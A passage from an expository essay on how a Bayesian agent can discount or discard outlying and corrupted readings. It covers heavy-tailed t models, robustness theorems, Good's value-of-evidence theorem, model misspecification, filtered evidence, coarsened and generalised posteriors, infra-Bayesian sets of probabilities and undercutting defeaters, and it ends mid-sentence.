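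Blinding stops the agent from steering the result, but the exclusion rule can still bias it. Karch repeated André's simulations with a real difference of 0.8 standard deviations between the groups. With normal data, a sample size of 250 and a pooled cut-off of 2, exclusion shrank the estimated difference by 18% on average, because it removed mostly low values from the lower group and high values from the higher one. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only 56% of the time.

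False positives can also return under pooled exclusion. Karch simulated two groups with equal means and skewed data, one with four times the variance of the other. A pooled cut-off of 3 removed only high values, mostly from the more variable group, so that group's mean fell further. The test then gave a false positive in 61% of the simulated experiments. André's simulations had not shown this because both groups always had the same distribution. Karch argues that excluding outliers within groups assumes the groups differ, while pooled exclusion assumes they don't.

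*The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a commentary on André's paper, defends separate limits in one situation that André did not simulate, where pooled limits would worsen an existing selection bias. So the choice again depends on how the bad readings arose, which is consistent with Airy's objection.

Karch concludes that researchers should delete values they can identify as errors but never delete one merely for being an outlier. To compare two means, Karch recommends the Yuen–Welch test, which trims a fixed share of the most extreme values from each group. Removing outliers within groups and then running an ordinary test inflates the false-positive rate, because the standard error is calculated as if the remaining values were the whole sample. The Yuen–Welch test avoids this because its standard error allows for the trimming.

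## How a Bayesian model can discount an outlier without deleting it

The chemists who analysed the copper readings reduced the weight of distant values with a formula designed for that purpose. A Bayesian agent can get a similar effect from Bayes' rule alone if it treats the precision of each reading as unknown. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probability theorist, proposed this in 1961.

The usual model gives every reading the same error variance. De Finetti gave each reading its own variance, which the agent has to infer. A reading far from the others probably has a large variance, which makes it weak evidence about the latent quantity. The agent therefore gives it little weight, without deleting it or having to declare it an outlier.

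### From unknown precision to heavy tails

Let r be a reading's error, measured in units of the usual spread, and let λ be the reading's precision, which is one divided by its variance. Suppose the error is normal once λ is known, and the prior for λ is a gamma distribution with mean 1. A number ν, called the degrees of freedom, sets how much the precision varies from reading to reading, with a large ν meaning that it hardly varies. To find the probability of an error r, the agent averages over every possible precision:

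p(r) ∝ ∫ √λ e^(−λr²/2) × λ^(ν/2 − 1) e^(−νλ/2) dλ ∝ (1 + r²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

The result is Student's t distribution. It looks much like the normal curve near the centre but is heavy-tailed, meaning it gives far-off values much more probability. With five degrees of freedom, an error of six units is over 100,000 times as likely as under the normal curve.

After the agent sees an error of r, its expected value for that reading's precision is

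(ν + 1)/(ν + r²)

With ν = 5, this precision is 1.2 for a reading exactly at the estimate, 1 for a reading one unit away and about 0.01 for a reading 24 units away. If the agent has no prior preference among values of the latent quantity, the peak of its posterior is the average of the readings weighted by these precisions. Because the weights depend on the estimate, the agent has to find both together.

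Other priors for the variance produce different tails. Sivia treats a laboratory's quoted error as a minimum, because conditions may have been worse than the laboratory thought but not better. If the true error has no upper limit, the probability of a reading falls only in inverse proportion to its distance from the latent quantity. The mixture of good and bad readings in the KSTAR calculation is a simpler case, with only two possible variances.

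### Six readings

Suppose an agent has the readings 1.5, 2.6, 0.3, 0.9, 2.2 and 25.5. If it models the errors as normal with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior centres on the mean, 5.5, and the agent is 95% sure that the true value is between 4.7 and 6.3. The first five readings are all below that range, and the sixth is far above it.

A t model with five degrees of freedom gives 1.57 with the sixth reading and 1.51 without it. That reading raises the median from 1.5 to 1.85, so the t model moves less in this case.

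Moving the sixth reading shows how the agent's response changes with distance. The entries below are the posterior peaks, with the spread kept at 1.

| Sixth reading | Normal model | t model, 5 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 3.5 | 1.83 | 1.82 |
| 4.5 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| 7.5 | 2.50 | 1.73 |
| 15.5 | 3.83 | 1.61 |
| 25.5 | 5.50 | 1.57 |
| 101.5 | 18.17 | 1.52 |

Under the t model, the sixth reading has the most influence when it is about 4.1, a little over two units from the estimate. Beyond that, its weight falls faster than its distance grows, so its pull weakens. By contrast, any sixth reading above 2.2 moves the median by the same amount. The t model has no cut-off at which a small change in the reading makes the estimate jump.

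### What the protection costs

A heavy-tailed model wastes some information when the data contain no outliers. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (Gagnon and Desgagné, 2026) reports that a t model with four degrees of freedom, a common recommendation, is about 90% efficient on normal data. The agent therefore needs about 11% more readings for the same accuracy than with a normal model.

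*Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global–local shrinkage priors* (2026) compares a normal model with a robust one on 120 normal observations, moving a single value by up to 30 standard deviations. As the value moves, the normal model's estimation error rises from 0.38 to 0.66, while the robust model's stays near 0.47. The robust model is therefore worse for small shifts and better for large ones.

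Sivia's version is more pessimistic, and its stated uncertainty is about twice as wide as necessary when the data are sound. But ordinary least squares can do much worse when they aren't. Sivia simulated points along a line with a slope of 10 and added a large rogue signal. Ordinary least squares gave a slope of −1.5 ± 0.8, which has the wrong sign and a small stated error. The pessimistic model gave 10.0 ± 1.7, and the model that treats the data as a mixture of good and bad readings gave 9.7 ± 0.9.

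### Rejecting the reading or rejecting the prior

When a reading disagrees with what the agent expected, either could be wrong. Suppose an agent expects a room to be at 20 °C, give or take a degree, and a thermometer with a usual error of one degree shows 30 °C. The thermometer could be off by about ten degrees, with the room near 20 °C, or the agent's expectation could be, with the room near 30 °C. The agent should favour the more probable explanation, which depends on the tails of its distributions for the room's temperature and the thermometer's error.

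In 1973, the British statistician Philip Dawid worked out when an agent will reject a reading completely as it moves farther away. Informally, the error distribution must have a heavier tail than the prior. If the prior has the heavier tail, the agent keeps the reading and rejects its prior. The table shows the results for the room, using normal distributions and t distributions with five degrees of freedom.

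| Prior for the room | Thermometer error | Peak of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| normal | t | 20.6 °C |
| t | normal | 29.4 °C |
| normal | normal | 25.0 °C |
| t | t | 20.5 °C and 29.5 °C |

With two t distributions, the tails match and the posterior has two peaks of equal height. This indicates that either the thermometer or the agent's expectation is badly wrong, but not which one. The posterior average is 25 °C, where the density is only about a sixth of its value at either peak. Reporting only the average would hide the two more likely temperatures.

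Two normal distributions also have matching tails, but they produce a compromise because the normal curve makes one large deviation far less probable than two moderate ones. A ten-degree gap could come from one deviation of ten degrees or from two of five. Under normal distributions, the two smaller deviations are about 70 billion times as probable as the single large one. The single large deviation is about five times as probable under the t distributions, so the agent attributes the gap to one source.

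A model can also discount a real outlier too heavily, as an example from baseball shows. A batting average is the share of a player's official attempts that end in a hit. Early in the 1970 season, 18 players averaged .265 after 45 attempts each, and one of them, Roberto Clemente, was hitting .400. A standard normal model uses the group as a prior and moves every player's average the same fraction of the way toward the group average, about four-fifths in this case. It predicted that Clemente would hit .290 over the rest of the season, and he hit .346.

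Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, replace the normal prior with heavy-tailed ones. Under a Cauchy prior, the estimate for a player near the group average still moves toward that average, but the prior has less influence the further a player's record is from it. Their best models reduced prediction error by up to 7%. Still, discarding the prior altogether would have been about as inaccurate for Clemente as using the normal model, because his early average of .400 overestimated his average for the rest of the season by almost as much as the model's .290 underestimated it.

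### When an outlier's influence disappears

Suppose the errors in an agent's readings have t distributions with a known spread, and k readings lie close together while m others lie together far away. If the true value is near one group, every reading in the other group must have a large error. As the gap between the groups grows, the posterior concentrates near the larger group, because that explanation requires fewer large errors. If the groups are the same size, the posterior keeps two peaks.

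An agent usually has to learn the spread too, and this gives an outlier another way to do damage. The agent can explain a far-off reading by deciding that all its readings are less precise than it thought. Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, shows that the t distribution only partly prevents this. If h is the error density and σ the spread, the probability of a distant reading y is proportional to (1/σ)h(y/σ). A t distribution with α degrees of freedom has a tail that falls like |y|^(−(α+1)), so for large y

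(1/σ)h(y/σ) ≈ σ^α h(y)

The factor h(y) is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. The factor σ^α remains however far away the outlier is, and it favours a larger spread. Gagnon calls this partial robustness.

The leftover factor also limits how many outliers the agent can handle. For large σ, each sound reading multiplies the posterior by about 1/σ and each outlier by σ^α. The sound readings can keep the estimated spread under control only if there are more than α of them for every outlier, so the share of outliers must be below

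1/(α + 1)

That is 20% for four degrees of freedom and about 9% for ten. (With five, the sound readings must outnumber the outliers by more than five to one. The six numbers above miss this by one reading, so that example depends on knowing the spread. A suitable prior for the spread relaxes the limit a little.)

Gagnon tested the limit on 20 points along a line by raising the last few together. With ten degrees of freedom and one outlier, the estimated slope eventually recovered. With three outliers, or 15% of the data, the slope kept increasing, much as it did under the normal model.

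An outlier's influence disappears completely only if the tail is heavier still. Gagnon considers densities that fall like 1/(|y|(log|y|)^(α+1)), which are only just thin enough for the total probability to be finite. Changing the spread barely changes such a density far from the centre, so the factor σ^α becomes 1. As the outliers move away, the posterior approaches the one the agent would have reached from the sound readings alone. Gagnon proves this for a common class of priors, provided outliers make up at most half the data.

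An earlier theorem, in *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression* (Gagnon, Desgagné and Bédard, 2016), allows much vaguer priors but requires a larger majority of sound readings. They must outnumber outliers by at least 2p − 1, where p is the number of coefficients the agent is estimating. A straight line has two coefficients, so the margin is three, and 20 readings can include up to eight outliers. The recommended distribution follows the normal curve exactly over a central region, typically 80–98% of the probability, and has very heavy tails outside it. In one example, the agent gives full weight to a reading between 30 and 32.5 and almost none to one beyond 38. The weight falls gradually in between, which seems right for a reading that may or may not be an outlier.

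### Gaps in the guarantee

These theorems describe outliers that move infinitely far away, in fairly simple models. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) reviewed fifty years of such results and wrote that they did not begin to address models as complex as those in everyday use. Researchers have since extended the results to several kinds of regression. But according to *Outlier-Robust Bayesian Multivariate Analysis with Correlation-Intact Sandwich Mixture* (2025), typical heavy-tailed models do not completely reject outliers when each observation has several related components.

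A model can also have heavy tails for the wrong variable. Pia and Vanhatalo (2026), in *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models*, study models that predict counts, such as the number of polar bears in an area, from environmental measurements. Some of these models completely reject an absurdly large count, but none rejects an absurd environmental measurement, such as one from a corrupted satellite image.

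In these models the expected count is proportional to e^(βx), where x is the environmental measurement and β is its effect. If a fault records x as a million, almost any nonzero β implies an expected count that is either astronomical or practically zero. An ordinary count therefore pushes the agent toward β = 0. Pia and Vanhatalo prove that in the limit this one corrupted value makes the agent certain that the measurement has no effect, even if all the sound data indicate otherwise.

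Their remedy is a mixture that also allows for corruption in x. When the errors were less extreme, the heavier-tailed count models did much better than the basic one even without it. But in data on polar bears in the Kara Sea, one moderately corrupted value from a satellite image had a large effect on the results.

### Whether to mend the model

Sivia argues that outliers are not really a problem for a Bayesian, because an outlier shows that the agent's model is inadequate. The statistician George Box had taken a similar view in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (Box, 1979), where he criticised keeping a model with normally distributed errors and inventing special estimators to protect it. He argued that statisticians who give extreme readings less weight must already believe that real errors have heavy tails or include outliers. Box thought they should put that belief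 into the model, where others could examine it, compare it with data and change it.

Box also thought researchers worried too much about outliers compared with other faults in their models. He described an analysis in which British car production and a commodity price index seemed to predict share prices six or seven quarters later, with very high statistical significance. The analysts had assumed that the errors in successive quarters were independent. When Box and a colleague allowed for correlation between them, the apparent effects vanished, and the current share price gave much better forecasts. Giving individual quarters less weight would not have corrected this mistake.

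Correcting the tails is difficult because an agent knows less about them than about any other part of the distribution. If errors follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, only about one in a hundred is more than four units from the centre, so an agent with a hundred readings has roughly one from which to learn the shape of the tails. Yet that shape determines whether the agent rejects an outlying reading or its prior, and how many outliers it can withstand.

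Box partly conceded this. He said that an agent with a large enough sample can check its assumptions, but that one with a small sample depends much more on its prior information, whether or not it uses Bayes' theorem. He added that even a small sample can help. Charles Darwin measured 15 pairs of plants, and the conclusion about their average difference in height depended heavily on the assumed shape of the errors. But the data made the shapes with unusually light tails implausible, and those shapes had produced the most discrepant answers.

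When the agent can find the cause of an outlier, fixing the model is clearly better than discounting the reading. If the sun was heating the thermometer, a model that includes the sun's effect will make better predictions than one that treats every sunny reading as imprecise. Sivia warns that robust methods may tempt people not to look for causes. But an agent often has to act before it finds the cause, and a heavy-tailed model limits the outlier's effect on its estimates in the meantime.

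Another option is not to model the tails at all. Gagnon and Desgagné compare Bayesian models with Tukey's biweight, an estimator for which a reading's distance stops mattering once it is far enough away. The biweight corresponds to no probability distribution, because a density that never falls below some fixed positive level has an infinite integral. They applied both approaches to data on how quickly rats crossed a box after different numbers of electric shocks. The data set was small and had many outliers for its size, and they weren't very far from the other points. The outliers visibly pulled the fitted line even in the model that is completely robust in the limit, while the biweight's line followed most of the points.

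A t model with about one degree of freedom also worked on the rat data, but analysts seldom choose such a model because it is inefficient when the data are sound. Gagnon and Desgagné instead recommend generalised Bayesian inference, which replaces the likelihood with a measure of how badly each hypothesis fits. Using the biweight as that measure, they estimated a slope of −0.41, close to the normal model's result without the outliers. The normal model gave −0.61 when the outliers were included. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) defines an influence function and a breakdown point for posteriors of this kind.

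The drawback is that the agent's posterior is no longer based on a model of how the readings arose, so its stated uncertainty is not meaningful until it is calibrated separately. The agent must also choose the distance beyond which extra error stops counting, much as it would have to choose a cut-off for a rejection rule.

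## Whether an ideal Bayesian agent ever has reason to discard data

A heavy-tailed model can reduce a distant reading's weight almost to zero, but the agent still updates on that reading. Many Bayesians think this is the only proper way to disregard an observation and that an ideal agent would never delete one. Their argument has four premises:

1. The agent's hypotheses include every way its sensors might fail.
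2. The agent updates by Bayes' rule.
3. Computing costs it nothing.
4. For such an agent, free evidence never lowers expected utility, the average value it expects from its choices.

If all four hold, deleting a reading can't help the agent. It can do harm, because a reading that is useless as evidence about the room may still be evidence about the thermometer.

### Good's theorem

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the name "principle of total evidence" for the requirement that an agent base its beliefs on everything it has observed. In 1957 A. J. Ayer asked what justifies this requirement. A bettor may know that the champion jockey will ride a horse named Eclipse, along with many other facts about the race. If probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, the probability that Eclipse wins given only the jockey is just as correct as the probability given everything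 the bettor knows, so the bettor needs some further reason to use the second.

I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out. (Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had reached similar results earlier.) Let u(a, h) be the utility of act a if hypothesis h is true. For each act a and possible reading e, define

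V(a, e) = Σₕ P(h) P(e | h) u(a, h)

The term V(a, e) is the amount that act a contributes to expected utility when the reading is e. An agent that ignores the reading has to choose one act for all readings, so the best it can expect is maxₐ Σₑ V(a, e). An agent that uses the reading can choose the best act for each one, which gives Σₑ maxₐ V(a, e). The second amount can't be smaller, because the agent that uses the reading could still choose the same act every time. It is larger unless some single act is best whatever the reading.

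Suppose a storeroom has a 20% chance of being too warm for the goods in it. Moving the goods costs 40, and leaving them in a warm room costs 100. Without a thermometer, the agent leaves them and expects to lose 20. Now it gets a thermometer that shows either "warm" or "fine". The thermometer works 90% of the time and otherwise shows either reading with equal probability. A "warm" reading raises the probability of a warm room to 83%, so the agent moves the goods. A "fine" reading lowers it to about 1%, so the agent leaves them. Its expected loss falls to 10.2.

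If the thermometer failed more than about 55% of the time, the agent would still update on the reading, but it would leave the goods whatever the reading was. Looking at the reading would then have no value, but it would do no harm.

Good's proof is about making a new observation, while Carnap's principle is about evidence the agent already has. Good replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation, so the agent should consult them whenever the cost is negligible.

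Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that Good's theorem is false as usually stated, because its proof relies on assumptions that can fail. One is that looking doesn't change what the agent is deciding about, but opening a refrigerator to read the thermometer inside, for example, lets in warm air. Cases like this can justify not looking, but they don't justify discarding a reading the agent has already seen.

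### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The expected utility in Good's theorem is the agent's own expectation. Suppose the storeroom thermometer is stuck on "warm", a fault the agent has not considered. The agent moves the goods every time and loses 40, whereas without the thermometer it would have lost 20 on average. Deleting the readings would halve its losses, but the agent calculates that each reading saves it 9.8.

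This agent has a misspecified model, meaning that its hypotheses do not contain the process that really produced the data. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out what such an agent comes to believe. Under certain conditions, its beliefs converge on the hypothesis h that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth,

D(p* ‖ pₕ) = E[log p*(x) − log pₕ(x)]

where p* is the true distribution of readings, pₕ is the distribution under h, and the average E is over readings from p*. The winning hypothesis is the one that gives the highest average log probability to the readings, which may not be the one that is right about the latent quantity.

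Suppose a room is at 20 °C, but a fault makes one reading in ten show 50 °C. The agent assumes normal errors with a standard deviation of one degree, so the temperature that best fits the readings is their average, 23 °C. After 10,000 readings, the agent believes the temperature is about 23 °C, give or take 0.02. Deleting the 50 °C readings would bring the estimate back to about 20 °C.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) give a related example in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. An agent that fits a normal curve will eventually learn the true mean and standard deviation of almost any distribution, but it may still be badly wrong about rare events. In the most extreme case, it underestimates the chance of a value six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of 14 million. They concede that even a modest sample would expose such a distribution. A distribution that looks normal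 in the middle but has somewhat heavier tails would be much harder to detect.

A Bayesian agent can also fail to converge to the closest hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a simulated agent that fits a curve to points. Each point depends on a coin toss. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is normal noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The right curve is therefore the flat line y = 0. The agent considers polynomials with up to 50 terms, including the flat line, but wrongly assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere.

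The flat line is the closest hypothesis by KL divergence. But after 100 points the agent's average curve was wavy and predicted badly, and in the main experiments the agent favoured more complex models as the sample grew. It did very well when Grünwald and van Ommen trained it without the points at zero, even though those were its most accurate observations, all lying exactly on the right line.

Grünwald and van Ommen explain this failure by pointing out that a blend of hypotheses can give the data a higher probability than any single hypothesis does. In their example, a blend of many wavy curves that agree near zero and disagree elsewhere can probably imitate noise that is absent at zero. An agent that cares only about the log probability of its data has no reason to object to the blend, but an agent that wants to predict y with a small squared error does. They say further study is needed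 to learn whether real data produce similar failures. In some of their experiments the agent recovered, but only with far more data than a correct model would need.

### Whether a nearly correct model is enough

No real agent can list every possible fault, so it might rely on a model that is only close to the truth. Owhadi and colleagues proved that whether this is good enough depends on how closeness is measured. If it is measured by total variation distance, two agents with almost identical models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, however much there is.

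In one example, an agent has a single reading of 0.5 from an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 and wants to estimate the distribution's mean. Under model A, the posterior estimate is 0.5. Model B is the same except that nearly all its distributions have a tiny gap around 0.5, where the density is a billion times lower. Only distributions with means very close to 1 lack the gap. The gap is so narrow that the two models are very close in total variation. But the reading is where the gap would be, so an agent with model B concludes that the mean is almost 1.

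Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the mathematics but object that someone has to see the data to know where to put the gaps. In their example, four readings between 0.15 and 0.40 give an estimate of 0.26. The gaps can push the estimate close to 1, but only in a model no statistician would accept, because it relies on a hypothesis under which four readings that low have a probability of about 10⁻³⁸.

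Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior depends on the data in any test of how sensitive a conclusion is to the prior, so rejecting that prior for this reason would mean rejecting all such tests. They also argue that an agent that learns can't be completely stable. In another example, the probability of an event is at most 0.5 before the data arrive. If every distribution must give the data the same probability, the maximum stays at 0.5, but the agent learns nothing. If that probability may differ from a reference value by a factor of two in either direction, the maximum rises to 0.8, and with a factor of ten it rises to 0.99.

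The statistician Michael Evans is also unconvinced. In his review of a later brittleness paper (*Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*), he points out that real measurements have limited precision and a limited range, so every practical problem is finite. He thinks the set of priors may be too large to be informative, and recommends checking the model against the data first, then the prior.

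The critics seem right that nobody would adopt model B, but ordinary models can have gaps too. A normal model with a standard deviation of one degree gives almost no probability to a reading 30 degrees from the true value, and this gap exists before any data arrive. If a fault produces one such reading in a thousand, the model is still within 0.001 of the true distribution in total variation, but a large enough fault can move its estimate any distance. An agent therefore needs a model that is nearly correct and also avoids giving near-zero probability to readings that a fault could produce.

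### Evidence that someone has selected

Listing the right hypotheses doesn't help an agent that can't calculate what they imply. This is especially clear with filtered evidence, which LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) imagines a clever arguer who wants to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave things out. Suppose there are ten possible signs, such as a blue stamp, each present on 60% of boxes with diamonds and 40% of empty ones. The arguer mentions three that are present. A buyer who starts at even odds and treats these as ordinary observations reaches odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, in favour of a diamond. But if the arguer would have mentioned every sign that was present, the other seven must be absent.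 The correct odds are then 1.5³ × (2/3)⁷, or about 5 to 1 against.

An ideal Bayesian therefore updates on the fact that this arguer, who chooses what to say in this way, made these statements. That requires a probability for everything the arguer might have said in every possible situation. In 2020 the researcher Abram Demski argued that this task can be intractable. In one version of the argument, a speaker states only mathematical truths. A listener who is certain of this should give zero probability to the speaker asserting any refutable statement. If the listener is open-minded about which truths the speaker might choose, it should also give some probability to the speaker asserting each provable statement. A program that calculated these probabilities exactly would always give an answer and could sort all provable statements from all refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no such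 program exists.

Updating on the statements alone avoids this calculation, but it doesn't correct for how the speaker selected them. A rough model of the speaker is often a good compromise, and it was all the buyer needed. If the buyer had no idea how the arguer chose the signs, ignoring all three would leave the odds even, which is closer to the correct answer than 3.4 to 1. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that using the evidence takes almost no effort.

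### Updating on data that are only nearly right

Some statisticians keep the simple model and change what the agent learns from the data. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, have the agent condition on a weaker fact than the exact readings, namely that ideal data from its model would have been close to them. If the agent measures closeness by KL divergence and puts an exponential prior on how close the data must be, the result is approximately

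posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^(α/(α + n))

where n is the number of readings and α is larger when the agent trusts its model more. The readings then count as nα/(n + α) readings, which is always less than α. With α = 100, even a million thermometer readings count as just under 100.

This prevents overconfidence but doesn't remove the effect of gross errors. In the room where one reading in ten is stuck at 50 °C, the agent's estimate after 10,000 readings would still be 23 °C, but its stated uncertainty would rise from 0.02 degrees to about 0.2. Measuring closeness by total variation distance helps more. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) shows that, with this distance and large samples, maximising the coarsened likelihood is approximately the same as re-weighting the data to suit the model best. An agent that allows for 10% corruption could then give the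 stuck readings almost no weight, which in practice is nearly the same as discarding them. If it allows for too much corruption, it will also down-weight sound readings.

Coarsening has other drawbacks. Lai et al. (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, note that it sacrifices predictive power and that choosing the threshold may take dozens of long computations. In their experiments, coarsening was often robust but failed in some simple cases.

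Grünwald and van Ommen also raise the likelihood to a power η, which they call the learning rate. A rate of 1 is ordinary Bayesian updating, and a rate of 0 means that the agent never learns. Their method, SafeBayes, sets η according to how well the agent's successive posteriors predict the data. In the coin-toss example, it set η to about 0.4, and the resulting curve predicted well. Treating η as one more unknown and learning it by Bayes' rule did not lower it nearly enough.

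The generalised Bayesian inference that Gagnon and Desgagné recommend goes further, with a measure of error, or loss, in place of the log-likelihood:

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−η Σᵢ loss(h, xᵢ))

If the loss is always between 0 and L, one reading can change the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of at most e^(ηL). Under a normal model with a standard deviation of one degree, a single reading of 50 °C favours 21 °C over 20 °C by more than a trillion to one. Suppose the agent instead uses half the squared distance as its loss and caps it at its value for three degrees, so that L = 4.5. With η = 1, a single reading can then change the odds by a factor of at most about 90. The reading of 50 °C is more than three degrees from both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the odds between them.

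But the agent then loses the guarantee in Good's theorem, which assumes that it acts on its ordinary posterior. In the storeroom example, with a learning rate of 0.3, a "warm" reading would raise the probability of a warm room only to 38%. Since moving the goods is worthwhile only above 40%, the agent would never move them. If its original model was right, it would lose the whole benefit of the thermometer.

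### Sets of probabilities

An agent that can't describe its sensor's faults could also consider a set of probability distributions instead of committing to one. Applying Huber's contamination model to its own beliefs, it considers every mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is its best model and Q is any distribution. This set is called the ε-contamination class. The agent chooses the act whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest. With ε = 0.2, the probability that the storeroom is warm ranges from 16% to 36%. The expected cost of leaving the goods is therefore at most 36, which is still less than the 40 it costs to move them.

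This caution can make free evidence harmful. Suppose the agent watches a coin toss that is unrelated to the room's temperature under P. The two might be related under Q; for example, heads might come up only when the room is warm. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, the probability of a warm room ranges from 13% to 47% after either heads or tails. Statisticians call this widening dilation. Leaving the goods could now cost 47, so the agent moves them however the coin lands. Before the toss it preferred to leave them, so it would have paid not to see the coin.

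The agent can avoid this by choosing a policy for all possible observations in advance and sticking to it. The best policy here is to leave the goods and ignore the coin. An agent that judges acts by their worst case may therefore have a reason to ignore an observation even when it has unlimited computing power.

Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with such sets, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). It is meant for agents whose hypotheses don't contain the true environment. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* presents a version in which a hypothesis is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss.

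A hypothesis can then be a partial description, such as "at least 90% of readings are sound, and the others can be anything", so the agent doesn't have to list the ways a wire can come loose. It still has a prior over many such hypotheses and learns which ones fit its observations, so it assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open. Defenders argue that this keeps the agent from being too pessimistic to act, since any regularity it could exploit can become part of a more precise hypothesis.

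An infra-Bayesian agent gives up accuracy about whatever its hypotheses leave unspecified. If faults follow a simple pattern that none of its hypotheses describes, it will guard against dangers that never arise. It also needs at least one hypothesis that is true in everything it does specify. For example, the hypothesis that at most 10% of readings are corrupted is false if all the sensors share a faulty clock. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over classical agents, but on worst-case performance, which infra-Bayesian agents are designed to optimise.

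### A Bayesian agent that mistrusts its source

People often respond to evidence less than Bayes' rule seems to require. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, show that such a person may still be a Bayesian who doubts the description of the evidence. Someone tells the agent that a signal s has probability σ(s | h) under hypothesis h. The agent trusts this description only to a degree τ and otherwise expects signals to follow some other pattern, ρ. Its posterior is

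P(h | s) ∝ [τσ(s | h) + (1 − τ)ρ(s | h)] P(h)

The formula resembles the one for the probability of a corrupted reading, with 1 − τ as the contamination share and ρ as the distribution of corrupted signals.

Noor and Yang give the example of a text message asking for money. A family member sends one with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 otherwise. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. Either request is twice as likely when the sender is in need, so an agent with complete trust would respond to both the same way. But a scammer pretending to be either person always asks for money. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that a message is genuine and thinks need and no need equally likely. A request from the family member raises the probability of need to 66%, close to the 67% that complete trust would give. A request from the acquaintance raises it only to 50.2%, because the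 agent is now almost 99% sure that the message is a scam.

This difference provides a test for mistrust. An experimenter can make a signal rarer by the same factor under every hypothesis, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and see whether the agent's bets change. If the agent trusts the signal completely, its bets will stay the same. Noor and Yang call this property Homogeneity. They prove that if an agent violates it but satisfies their other conditions for Bayesian updating, one can represent the agent as a Bayesian with partial trust. If some experiment also leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, one can infer both τ and ρ exactly from its choices. Several prominent models of non-Bayesian updating satisfy Homogeneity, so the test can distinguish them from mistrust. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they did not fully trust the source.

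If ρ is the same under every hypothesis, as with the scammer, the agent underreacts to every signal, and more so to rarer ones. Such unwarranted mistrust can also reinforce what the agent already believes. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time, but the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its results are coin flips. If the agent is already 90% sure of a hypothesis, true or false, a result that contradicts it lowers the agent's trust in the test, and a result that agrees with it raises that trust. Averaged over the results the agent should expect from a sound test, its confidence rises from 90% to 92%. With complete trust, the average would stay at 90%.

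Noor and Yang conclude that an agent with doubts about its source should enlarge its model and keep using Bayes' rule. This is good advice for an agent that can describe ρ, but an agent that has never thought of scams cannot. Their test also assumes that τ and ρ stay fixed while the experimenter changes the stated probabilities. That may not hold if the stated probabilities themselves affect trust, as they would if a seller claimed that a cheap thermometer never fails.

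## Withdrawing trust from evidence already accepted

An agent often finds a reason to doubt an observation only after accepting it. Suppose an agent sees a ball that looks red and becomes confident that it is red. It then learns that the lamp in the room was red and would have made a ball of any colour look red. The agent has learned nothing new about the ball, but it should now be less sure of the colour. Whether Bayes' rule will make it less sure depends on what it recorded when it looked.

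### Rebutting and undercutting evidence

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can defeat a conclusion. Rebutting evidence is a reason to think the conclusion is false. Undercutting evidence is a reason to think the earlier observation was unreliable, so that it no longer supports the conclusion. Pollock's example of undercutting evidence is learning that a ball that looks red is lit by a red lamp. Pollock (2001) notes in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* that the lamp is no reason to think the ball is some other colour, since red things look red in red light too.

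Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives another example. Someone who has seen many swans, all white, concludes that every swan is white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some are not, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's report without showing it to be false, because an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. Once Herbert's report is discounted, the observations of white swans again justify the original conclusion.

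Sharon and Spectre point out in *Dogmatism Repuzzled* that if a claim was unlikely to begin with, anything that discredits the evidence for it also counts against the claim. If only one ball in a hundred is red, an agent that learns about the lamp goes back to being 99% sure that the ball is not red.

### The red lamp

Suppose half the balls are red, and the lamp is red one time in ten, whatever the colour of the ball. In white light the agent's sight is 95% accurate, and in red light everything looks red. A ball then looks red with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. It both looks red and is red with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4775. After looking, the agent's confidence should therefore be

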